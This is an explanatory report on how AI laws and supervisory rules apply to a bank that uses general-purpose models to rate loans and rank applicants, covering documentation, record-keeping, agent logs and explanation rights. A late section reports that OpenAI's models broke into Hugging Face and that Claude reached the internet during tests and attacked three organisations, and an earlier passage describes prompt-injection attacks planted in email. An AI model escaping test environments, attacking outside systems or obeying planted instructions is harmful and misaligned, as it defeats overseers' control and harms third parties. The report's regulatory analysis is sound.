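| CV ranking | It evaluates and ranks job applicants | Requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

### When nobody named a high-risk purpose

The bank decided what its loan system was for when it wrote the instructions. A ready-made assistant that a company sells for writing, research and "everyday office work" is harder to classify. A manager who subscribes to one might paste in 40 CVs and ask for the best five, even though the seller never mentioned hiring.

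Under the act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, the sales materials and the technical documentation. In its draft, the European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of that purpose if the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude them, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The assistant can therefore be high-risk even if its provider never mentions such uses. One sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the advertising promotes them.

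What the seller wrote therefore decides who has the provider's duties:

- If the seller left high-risk uses open, the assistant is already a high-risk system. The seller is its provider and the bank is a deployer.
- If the seller clearly and consistently excluded such uses, the assistant is not high-risk when the bank buys it. By using it to select applicants, the bank changes its purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25.
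- If the bank buys access to a model and builds its own hiring system, as in the main example, it is the provider of that system from the start.

A deployer can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

A bank that becomes the provider in this way has to document and test a system it didn't build. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, therefore requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

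The more clearly the company excludes a use, the more likely the bank is to become the provider, and the less help the bank can demand. The rule is defensible, since a company that forbids a use shouldn't have to support it. But the bank shouldn't use such an assistant to rank applicants, because it would have the duties and might have no way to meet them.

A bank is in a better position if it builds on a model it has openly bought for the purpose. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The bank should negotiate this agreement before it builds the system, while it can still choose another supplier.

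DLA Piper reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It warns that companies may find this difficult to rebut because many of them advertise their assistants for recruitment and legal work. There is good reason for the presumption, because without it a company could earn money from customers who use its assistant for hiring while leaving every duty to those customers.

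The draft's weak point is that it uses foreseeability as a reason to count a use as intended, whereas the act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside a system's intended purpose. A capable model can do nearly every office task, so a foreseeability test excludes very little. The company's marketing is a better guide to which uses it intends, and an inspector can check that marketing.

The classification of these uses is not yet settled. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines and published a draft on 19 May. The European Commission's consultation page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July as the closing date for comments, and no final version had appeared by late autumn. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the act authoritatively. For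 now, a bank can use the draft to predict how an inspector will think, but it should keep a written record of its own reasoning for borderline cases.

### The new timetable

Lawmakers changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026, a few days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The dates that matter most here are:

- 2 August 2026: Article 50 applies, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.
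- 2 December 2026: providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August must mark their output.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply, 16 months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply, a year later than planned.

The bank's chat has therefore needed its notice since August, but the high-risk rules will not apply to its loan and hiring systems for another year. Laws on data protection, discrimination and credit already apply to those systems.

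The European Union says the delay is mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to supervise the rules. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself how much transparency is enough.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the standards were late. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries had not appointed their authorities a year after the deadline.

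Clancy reports that banks welcomed the extra time. Digital rights groups, including the EDRi network, opposed the wider package as a rollback of protections. The EU's data protection authorities had also voiced concern, and in January 2026 they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Their suggestion has some merit, because a bank can write down what its income rating is for and how often it is wrong without a European standard. But it would need, or at least benefit from, a standard to judge whether an error rate of 4% is acceptable.

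The Future of Privacy Forum takes a milder view, noting that the amendments left the act's core obligations and philosophy unchanged. That is true of the text, but the delay can also exempt more systems, because the high-risk rules cover those already in use on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this to types of system, so once one unit is lawfully on the market, providers can add more units of the same design without new obligations. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for a private bank have no such deadline.

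A bank that launches its loan system in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk rules for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. By postponing the start of the rules, lawmakers gave companies 16 more months to launch systems that qualify for this exemption. Such an exemption makes sense for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it is a poor fit for a system built on a general-purpose model, because the model's provider may update it several times a year and retire old versions. It isn't clear whether a new version of the model counts as a significant change to the design of the bank's system. If it does, few such systems will stay exempt for long. If it doesn't, a bank could replace the part that produces the ratings and keep its exemption.

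The new dates may also cause the original problem again. The European Commission first proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards and other support were available, or by a set date at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late a third time. The bank would be unwise to wait for the standards. It can already describe each use, collect test results and ask its supplier for documentation, all of which it will need under any standard.

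### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines two of the triggers. It lists "high-impact" areas, including loan screening and hiring, and sets separate safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a thousand times the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Companies must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact or generative AI, and they must label generated output. These duties already apply, but the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

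For high-impact AI, the Korean act also requires a plan for explaining the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and for outlining the training data, as far as technically feasible. The feasibility limit is realistic for a general-purpose model, but it may weaken the duty. The bank could say it can't reconstruct why the model rated someone 2, and it might be right. A regulator would then have to judge whether the bank could have designed a system that is easier to explain.

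In China, the duties depend more on whether a company offers a service to the public and whether that service can influence public opinion. The interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with that kind of influence. They don't cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Since September 2025, separate rules have also required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

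For the bank, this nearly reverses the EU's order of priority. Its chatbot gets the most attention under these rules because it is offered to the public, while an income rating used only within the lending department falls outside the generative AI measures. China regulates automated decisions about individuals mainly through its personal information law.

### Bank supervisors

Bank supervisors consider what could go wrong when a bank relies on a model, including for the bank itself. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk management in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI and is not limited to lending, so a Canadian bank would also have to list its CV-ranking system, rate its risk, and apply stricter controls where the risk is higher.

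In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the standard US approach in guidance called SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A rating from 1 to 5 fits that definition quite well, but a chatbot's paragraph about overdraft fees does not. Under the guidance, people independent of a model's developers had to check its logic and compare its results with what later happened, and a bank remained responsible for models it bought.

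The US agencies appear to have replaced that text in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative AI, so a bank should confirm with its supervisor which expectations apply. If the exclusion covers the income rating, the part of the loan system that is hardest to explain would have the least specific guidance. The bank would still have to manage the risk under its general duty to operate safely, and the older method of independent checks and comparison with real outcomes would still be sensible.

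## Documenting a general-purpose model

The bank can describe its own instructions and points table, but it relies on the model's provider to explain how the model was developed and where it tends to fail. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document this information. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach it.

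### Three documents for different readers

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online guide to the act, lists the documents a provider has to write:

- A technical file for the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, and for national authorities. It covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. Authorities receive it only if they ask.
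- Documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems, as the bank does. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the act.
- A public summary of the content the provider used for training, which follows a template from the AI Office.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Annex XI requires the technical file to include the computing power, time and energy used in training. Annex XII requires the documentation for other companies to cover the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can be built into.

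The public summary mainly helps people who want to know whether a provider used their work, such as authors and publishers. It does little for someone who was refused a loan. Even with a complete list of websites, she couldn't tell whether the model had learned from them to associate short, plain sentences with unsteady work.

Providers of open-source models must publish the training summary, but they don't have to write the first two documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. If the bank downloaded an exempt model, it could inspect every weight but would have no right under Article 53 to documentation of the model's limits. Open release doesn't by itself supply the missing documentation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition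 of open-source AI requires.

### Who sees which field

Providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 53. Its transparency chapter includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, that marks who may see each piece of information. These are some of its fields:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
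|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of weights | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Maximum size of an input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Categories of source for the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process and reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
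| Computing power used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Software and hardware needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The form also recommends lengths for most of the written answers. These add up to about 3,000 words, of which a company like the bank would see about 1,100. The bank has no use for some of what it doesn't see, such as the exact computing power. But it also doesn't see the answer on bias. Because the bank has to check its loan system for discrimination, it would help to know what the provider did about bias in the training data and what it left undone.

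The form has no field for test results, although Article 53 requires the technical file to include the results of the model's evaluation, so a provider could complete the whole form and still owe the authorities those results. The code's separate safety chapter for the most powerful models covers evaluations of severe risks, but not of everyday errors such as misjudging someone's income. Companies that build on a model can ask for further information they need to understand it or comply with the act, and providers that have signed the code commit to supplying it. The bank should ask for this information, because the standard answers won't show how often the model is wrong.

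Authorities face limits too. A national authority must go through the AI Office, and its request must state a legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The form specifically mentions requests to check a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model. An inspector checking the bank's loan system could therefore obtain the provider's answer on bias, which the bank can't see. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, the law firm Crowell & Moring points out that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

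### From the model's documentation to instructions for use

Further down the supply chain, Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions must also explain how staff are to oversee the system and help them interpret its output. The bank is the provider of its loan system, so it has to write these instructions for its own lending department.

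A bank that uses a general-purpose model to rate applications can copy a few facts from the model's documentation, such as its name and version, the maximum length of an input and any uses the provider prohibits, but it has to find out the rest itself. Suppose the bank compares the model's ratings of 1,000 old applications with those of its staff. The model gives 80 applicants (8%) a lower rating than the staff did, including 36 of the 200 self-employed applicants (18%) and 44 of the 800 employees (5.5%).

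Each grade is worth 12 points and approval requires 50, so a self-employed applicant who deserves between 50 and 61 points will lose her loan if the model rates her one grade too low. To catch such errors, the bank could instruct loan officers to read the original description themselves whenever a self-employed applicant scores between 38 and 49. The model's provider could not have written this instruction because it didn't know the five-point scale, the applicants or what the bank means by a steady income.

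The provider's own description would probably be much vaguer. The *Model Documentation Form* gives "data analysis" and "customer support" as examples of intended uses, and "decision support systems" as an example of what a model can become part of. The last phrase covers the income rating, but also thousands of other uses the provider has never tested. A provider can warn that results vary with the wording of an input, but it can't say how much they vary for a self-employed roofer describing a slow winter.

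Despite this limit, a provider should still document its model thoroughly. It may know that the model does worse on short texts or in some languages, and if it documents this, the bank could test those cases first. The bank will also have to recheck its 18% figure whenever the model changes, so it would be sensible for the written agreement with the supplier to include advance notice of updates and a few months' access to the old version.

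### California and New York

California and New York also require companies that train the largest models to make disclosures, but these concern the risk of catastrophe. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The law's text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. The report includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

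Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

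The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it in March 2026, and it is now very close to California's law, though stricter in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the largest must file a statement naming their main owners with a new state office. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $1 million per violation in California, according to PolicyRisk. New York opened registration on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027.

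These laws do almost nothing to explain a decision such as a wrongly refused loan, which falls far short of a catastrophe. Neither law requires a developer to say how accurate its model is at ordinary tasks. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not exaggerated claims about how well a model reads financial documents. Consumer protection law might cover those claims. The bank could still learn from a transparency report whether the developer restricts credit or hiring uses. The reports are most valuable to the public as evidence of how a company handles dangerous capabilities.

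### Model cards and system cards

Both states accept a model card or system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information. These documents are older than the laws. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that lists a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. Their examples were two narrow systems, a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. As general-purpose models spread, companies began to publish longer system cards, which also describe the safety measures around a model.

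Newer cards don't always contain more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared what OpenAI disclosed about enforcing its usage rules for GPT-4 and o3. The 2023 card for GPT-4 described reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings and bans. The 2025 card for o3 had far less about enforcement, though it did include, for example, a remark that the model can refuse to create an image if a request may break the rules.

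Google published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model on 13 October 2026, the day it made the model generally available. *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a weekly digest from the Japanese news site FORSMILE, highlights two results. The model solved all 12 of Google's simulated cyberattack scenarios, while its predecessor solved five. In adversarial tests, where testers try to get a model to comply with harmful requests, violations fell by almost half. The digest notes that these are Google's own evaluations.

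The first result shows that the model has become more capable of attacks. Disclosing this goes against Google's commercial interest, which makes the result more believable, but an outsider can't repeat the test without the scenarios and the software the model used. The test also can't measure further improvement, because a much stronger model would get the same score.

The second result is harder to interpret. A fall by half could be from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and only the second would reassure a bank about to offer the model to customers. Anyone with paid access can send the model their own harmful requests and count the violations. They would learn something useful about the model, but to confirm Google's figure they would need the same requests, the same rules for counting a violation and access to the older model. Google's claim that the model accepts about a million tokens of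 input is easy to check, because a customer can submit a very long text.

Neither result would help the bank write its instructions for use. The bank would want error rates for reading informal descriptions of work, broken down by the kind of person who wrote them. It would also want to know whether the published test questions were in the training data, since a model can score well on questions it was trained on.

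### How much companies disclose

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on this kind of information. Their index, now in its third edition, has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies filled in a report on their flagship model, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

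The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, probably because their customers ask for this information before they buy. That is encouraging for the bank, which can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

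The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the index changed. The researchers made many indicators stricter, and of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. They also added companies that disclose little, and fewer companies wrote their own reports. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but did not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, and Meta's score roughly halved.

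Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned on average 15% of the available points for its basic properties, such as size and languages, compared with 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their model's capabilities, but only two provided the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four published risk evaluations when they released the model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Six had no published procedure for numbering and retiring versions.

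The index counts disclosures, so a company can score highly without its model being explainable. A company can even earn a point by naming a supplier that has the missing information. IBM's score of 95 shows that it publishes a great deal, but not how well it could explain a particular output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track progress on explainability doesn't exist.

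### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures for computing power, combined with a model's size, architecture and a summary of its data, could reveal Google's methods to competitors and attackers. It also argued that details of its training data could help people poison the data by planting texts that make the model misbehave. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators, each time in the same words. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

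The trade secret argument is fairly strong for computing power and architecture. IBM's example doesn't refute it, because IBM's Granite 3 8B is a small model that the company says cost $10 million, so IBM had less to lose than a company with a far more expensive model. But the argument is weak for a version history or for the overlap between training and test data, which would reveal little about how to build a competing model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their data. This may well be true, but it is a poor justification for secrecy, since copyright holders need the information to find out whether they have a claim.

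The risk that documentation will be misused depends on how detailed it is. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a company should give it only to authorities and trusted testers. A general description is much safer. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, already describe how they protect their models' weights from theft.

Cost is the least persuasive reason for withholding documentation. Writing about 3,000 words is a small task for a company that spends millions on training. If the company withholds a known weakness, hundreds of banks that use the model may each have to pay to discover it. Article 53 doesn't require companies to test every possible use, which would be unreasonable.

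In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what information companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it could inform. By that test, the exact computing power can stay with the AI Office, because knowing it wouldn't change what the bank or its applicants do. Every company that builds on the model should receive its known failures, test results with enough detail to repeat the tests, and notice of new versions.

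The *Model Documentation Form* is right to give different readers different information, but it withholds the answer on bias from companies that have to prevent discrimination. California and New York have a better rule for redactions. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If the EU applied this rule to documentation for other companies, the bank would at least know what information to ask for.

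## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

Suppose the bank refuses a self-employed designer a loan in March, and she complains in October. By then the supplier has replaced the model, the lending department has rewritten the instructions, and nobody remembers the case. The bank can still recalculate her score of 34, because it has the points table and her figures. But it can't recalculate the rating of 2 that went into the score, because it never had the model's weights. If nobody saved the rating and what led to it, the bank can't explain the rating to her.

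The model's documentation doesn't help here because it describes the model in general, not what the bank sent it on a particular day. Ordinary logs may not help much either. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that company software tends to save an AI service's inputs and outputs without recording the model version, the prompt's wording, the documents the system looked up or the thresholds it applied.

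### What to keep

Someone who wasn't there should be able to follow the decision from the application to the refusal letter. For a language model or an agent, that takes the following:

| What to keep | Question it helps to answer | Who has it in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Input, such as the applicant's description and figures | Did the bank use the right facts? | The bank; a credit bureau has the payment history behind the figures |
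| Model version and settings | Which other decisions came from the same model? | The supplier; the bank only if it saves them with each answer |
| Instructions, points table and thresholds, with version numbers | What did the bank ask for, and how did it use the answer? | The bank, or a software firm that set up the system |
| Retrieved documents | Was the source wrong, or did the model misread it? | The bank |
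| Tools called, with inputs and results | What did an agent do? | The bank and whoever runs the tool |
| Output, before and after other software changed it | Did the model or the other software cause the error? | The bank |
| Human approvals and changes | Who decided, and what did they see? | The bank |
| The weights themselves | What would the same model do with a different input? | The supplier |

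The bank should save the documents themselves, not just links to them. If the chat quotes an overdraft fee from a product page and the bank edits the page a week later, the link will lead to a fee the customer never saw. The bank also needs one reference number for all the entries in a case, because a single application may involve several requests to the model, a query to a credit bureau and an officer's note in a different program.

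The record of a human approval needs more than a name and a time. An entry such as "approved by officer 14 at 09:31" shows that she clicked a button, but not whether she read anything. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The bank could also record what the officer saw, what she changed and a short reason. If she approved 40 refusals in ten minutes, the times alone would suggest that she wasn't checking them. Recording her screen all day would mostly collect information about her that has little to do with the decisions.

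### What the AI Act requires

The act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so from 2 December 2027 they will cover the bank's loan and hiring systems but not its customer chat. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its guide to the act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use.

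These purposes do not include explaining an individual decision to a person. A bank could log enough to notice that ratings had dropped in June, but not enough to reconstruct any individual refusal.

The act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. These logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the act doesn't specify which data other systems must record. This flexibility suits the variety of systems, but a bank, for example, may not learn which data it should have kept until someone asks for them.

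Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Data protection law may require a different period, since the logs contain personal details. Banks must keep the logs with the records they hold under financial services law.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs of a loan decision. The designer complained after seven months, and a bank that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted hers. The act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which should lead lenders to keep logs for longer, but it doesn't say how long.

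Neither article covers the company that supplies the model, because it isn't the provider or deployer of the loan system. The bank therefore has to secure the supplier's evidence through the written agreement that the act requires between them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the July amendments, made breaches of this requirement punishable by a fine.

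### One refused loan

Suppose the bank did keep a full record. It contains the designer's description ("I design packaging for three food companies, and January is usually quiet"), version 7 of the instructions, the model's version, the rating of 2, the total of 34 and the refusal. It also shows that no officer read her description. The bank's rule is that an officer reads the description when a self-employed applicant scores between 38 and 49. A rating of 3 would have given her 46 points, so an officer would have read it, and a rating of 4 would have got her the loan.

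In October, the bank sends the same description and instructions to the new model, which gives her a 4. This doesn't prove the March rating was wrong. The new model may rate such descriptions more accurately, it may give everyone higher ratings, or the 4 may be due to chance. The bank can test the second possibility by having the new model rate the 1,000 old applications its staff have already rated, but it still won't learn why the old model gave her a 2.

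Even when the model stays the same, the same input can give different outputs, because the software doesn't always pick the token with the highest score. Suppose the supplier still offers the March version, and the bank runs her description through it 100 times. The model gives a 2 on 71 runs, a 3 on 24 and a 4 on five. Her refusal was then partly bad luck, since 29 of the runs would have sent her application to an officer or led to the loan. A single rerun would probably have given another 2 and seemed to confirm the decision.

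The bank can set the software to always pick the highest-scoring token. This removes most of the variation, although small rounding differences on the supplier's servers can still change a close result. But this setting only hides how close the result was. It would be better to rate each application five times from the start, save all five ratings and send the case to an officer if the ratings differ.

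The record is still useful even if the March version is gone. An officer can read the designer's description, apply the bank's definition of a steady income and decide again. The bank can also find every other self-employed applicant to whom the same version gave a 2 and reread their descriptions. Without the version number, it wouldn't know which refusals to reopen. The designer would get a proper decision, but not an explanation of the first one.

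A bank that wants to be able to rerun old decisions could download an open model and keep a copy of each version it uses. It would then have to run the model securely itself and might have to accept weaker performance.

### Recording what an agent does

Suppose the bank has an agent check applicants' contracts. The agent reads the designer's application, emails her largest client, receives a reply, enters "temporary" in her file and passes the file on for rating. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic systems partly as systems that act much more often than people check them. One mistake can therefore affect many later steps before anyone notices.

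The bank could save the reasoning the agent writes down as it works, or a record of its actions: which tools it called, with what inputs, with whose permission and with what result. There is a good case for prioritising the actions. Article 12 is about events, and responsibility depends largely on what the agent did and what the bank had allowed it to do. Outsiders can also check an action, since the client has a copy of the email, but they can't check the reasoning in the same way. The written reasoning may also not match what drove the model, and Syed and colleagues count such after-the-fact rationalisation among the transparency failures of agents.

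A record of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. In the designer's case, the record shows that the agent received the sentence "we renew her contract every September" and then entered "temporary". The agent may have misread the sentence, or the bank's instructions may have led it to treat yearly contracts as temporary. The bank can investigate by repeating the step with the sentence or the instructions changed, but only if it saved everything the agent read.

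The full text also matters because an attacker may have planted instructions in it. Syed and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, a much older model. If the log contained only "read email", an investigator would miss the cause.

The objection is right that actions alone don't explain a decision. That is a good reason to keep the agent's reasoning too, since it can suggest what to test. But the bank should store the reasoning as text the model produced, not as the established reason for the decision.

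### What authorities can demand

The designer could complain to an authority, and which one is responsible depends on who built the system. The European Commission's AI Office can request documents and information from a general-purpose model's provider, evaluate the model and request measures such as a fix. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The office might find a fault in the model that rated the designer, but these powers don't let it decide whether the bank treated her properly.

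The European Parliament and Council's July amendments added Articles 75a to 75d, which apply to AI systems rather than to model providers as such. They cover a system only if the same company or group developed both the system and its model, as with a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office can order such a company to give access to the system, explain it and retain data. It can also inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. A company that ignores a binding request for information may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

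The power to order a company to retain data is particularly useful. The AI Office can act on an infringement for five years, but companies need only keep logs for six months, so a company may lawfully delete the evidence long before anyone becomes suspicious. Inspections will be less useful against companies that develop their models in the United States, because the inspection power covers only premises in the EU.

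None of these new powers applies to the bank's loan system, because the bank built it on another company's model and because the powers exclude financial institutions' systems that a financial supervisor oversees. The bank's national financial supervisor would therefore be the one to ask for the designer's file. If an equality body suspected discrimination, it could obtain the documentation it needs through that supervisor.

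### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first major inquiry is about what agents did rather than how companies documented their models. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

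*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also wants information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. To count the incidents, the companies need records of what their agents did, including during tests that seemed to go well.

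No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected a formal investigation in December or January. An investigation could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

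The act exempts research, so it is unclear whether it covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes sense for experiments whose effects stay in the laboratory, but these agents entered other organisations' systems. If the exemption covers them anyway, the Commission will have the least power over models when they are newest and least understood.

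The Commission also relies on the companies to report accurately. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

An assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what such verification could achieve. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

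In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

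METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version said that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but its readers couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

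METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers still can't see most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

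The bank could negotiate a smaller version of this arrangement. Its supplier would keep the March model, and an independent assessor would run the designer's description on it, first as written and then with single phrases changed. The assessor would report only the ratings, which would reveal very little about how the supplier built its model.

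## What a person must be told about a decision

The bank's record of the refusal helps the designer only if the bank has to tell her what is in it. In the EU, she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two newer laws, one on consumer credit and one on AI. But lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR entitled anyone to an explanation.

### The dispute over the GDPR

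The GDPR lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017, Goodman and Flaxman read this phrase as a right to explanation (Babic and Cohen, 2024). Wachter and colleagues replied that people had much weaker rights under the regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) recounts the dispute. The sceptics had a good argument, because only recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and recitals are introductory remarks that don't bind anyone. On that reading, the bank could have described its lending system in general terms without mentioning the designer's rating.

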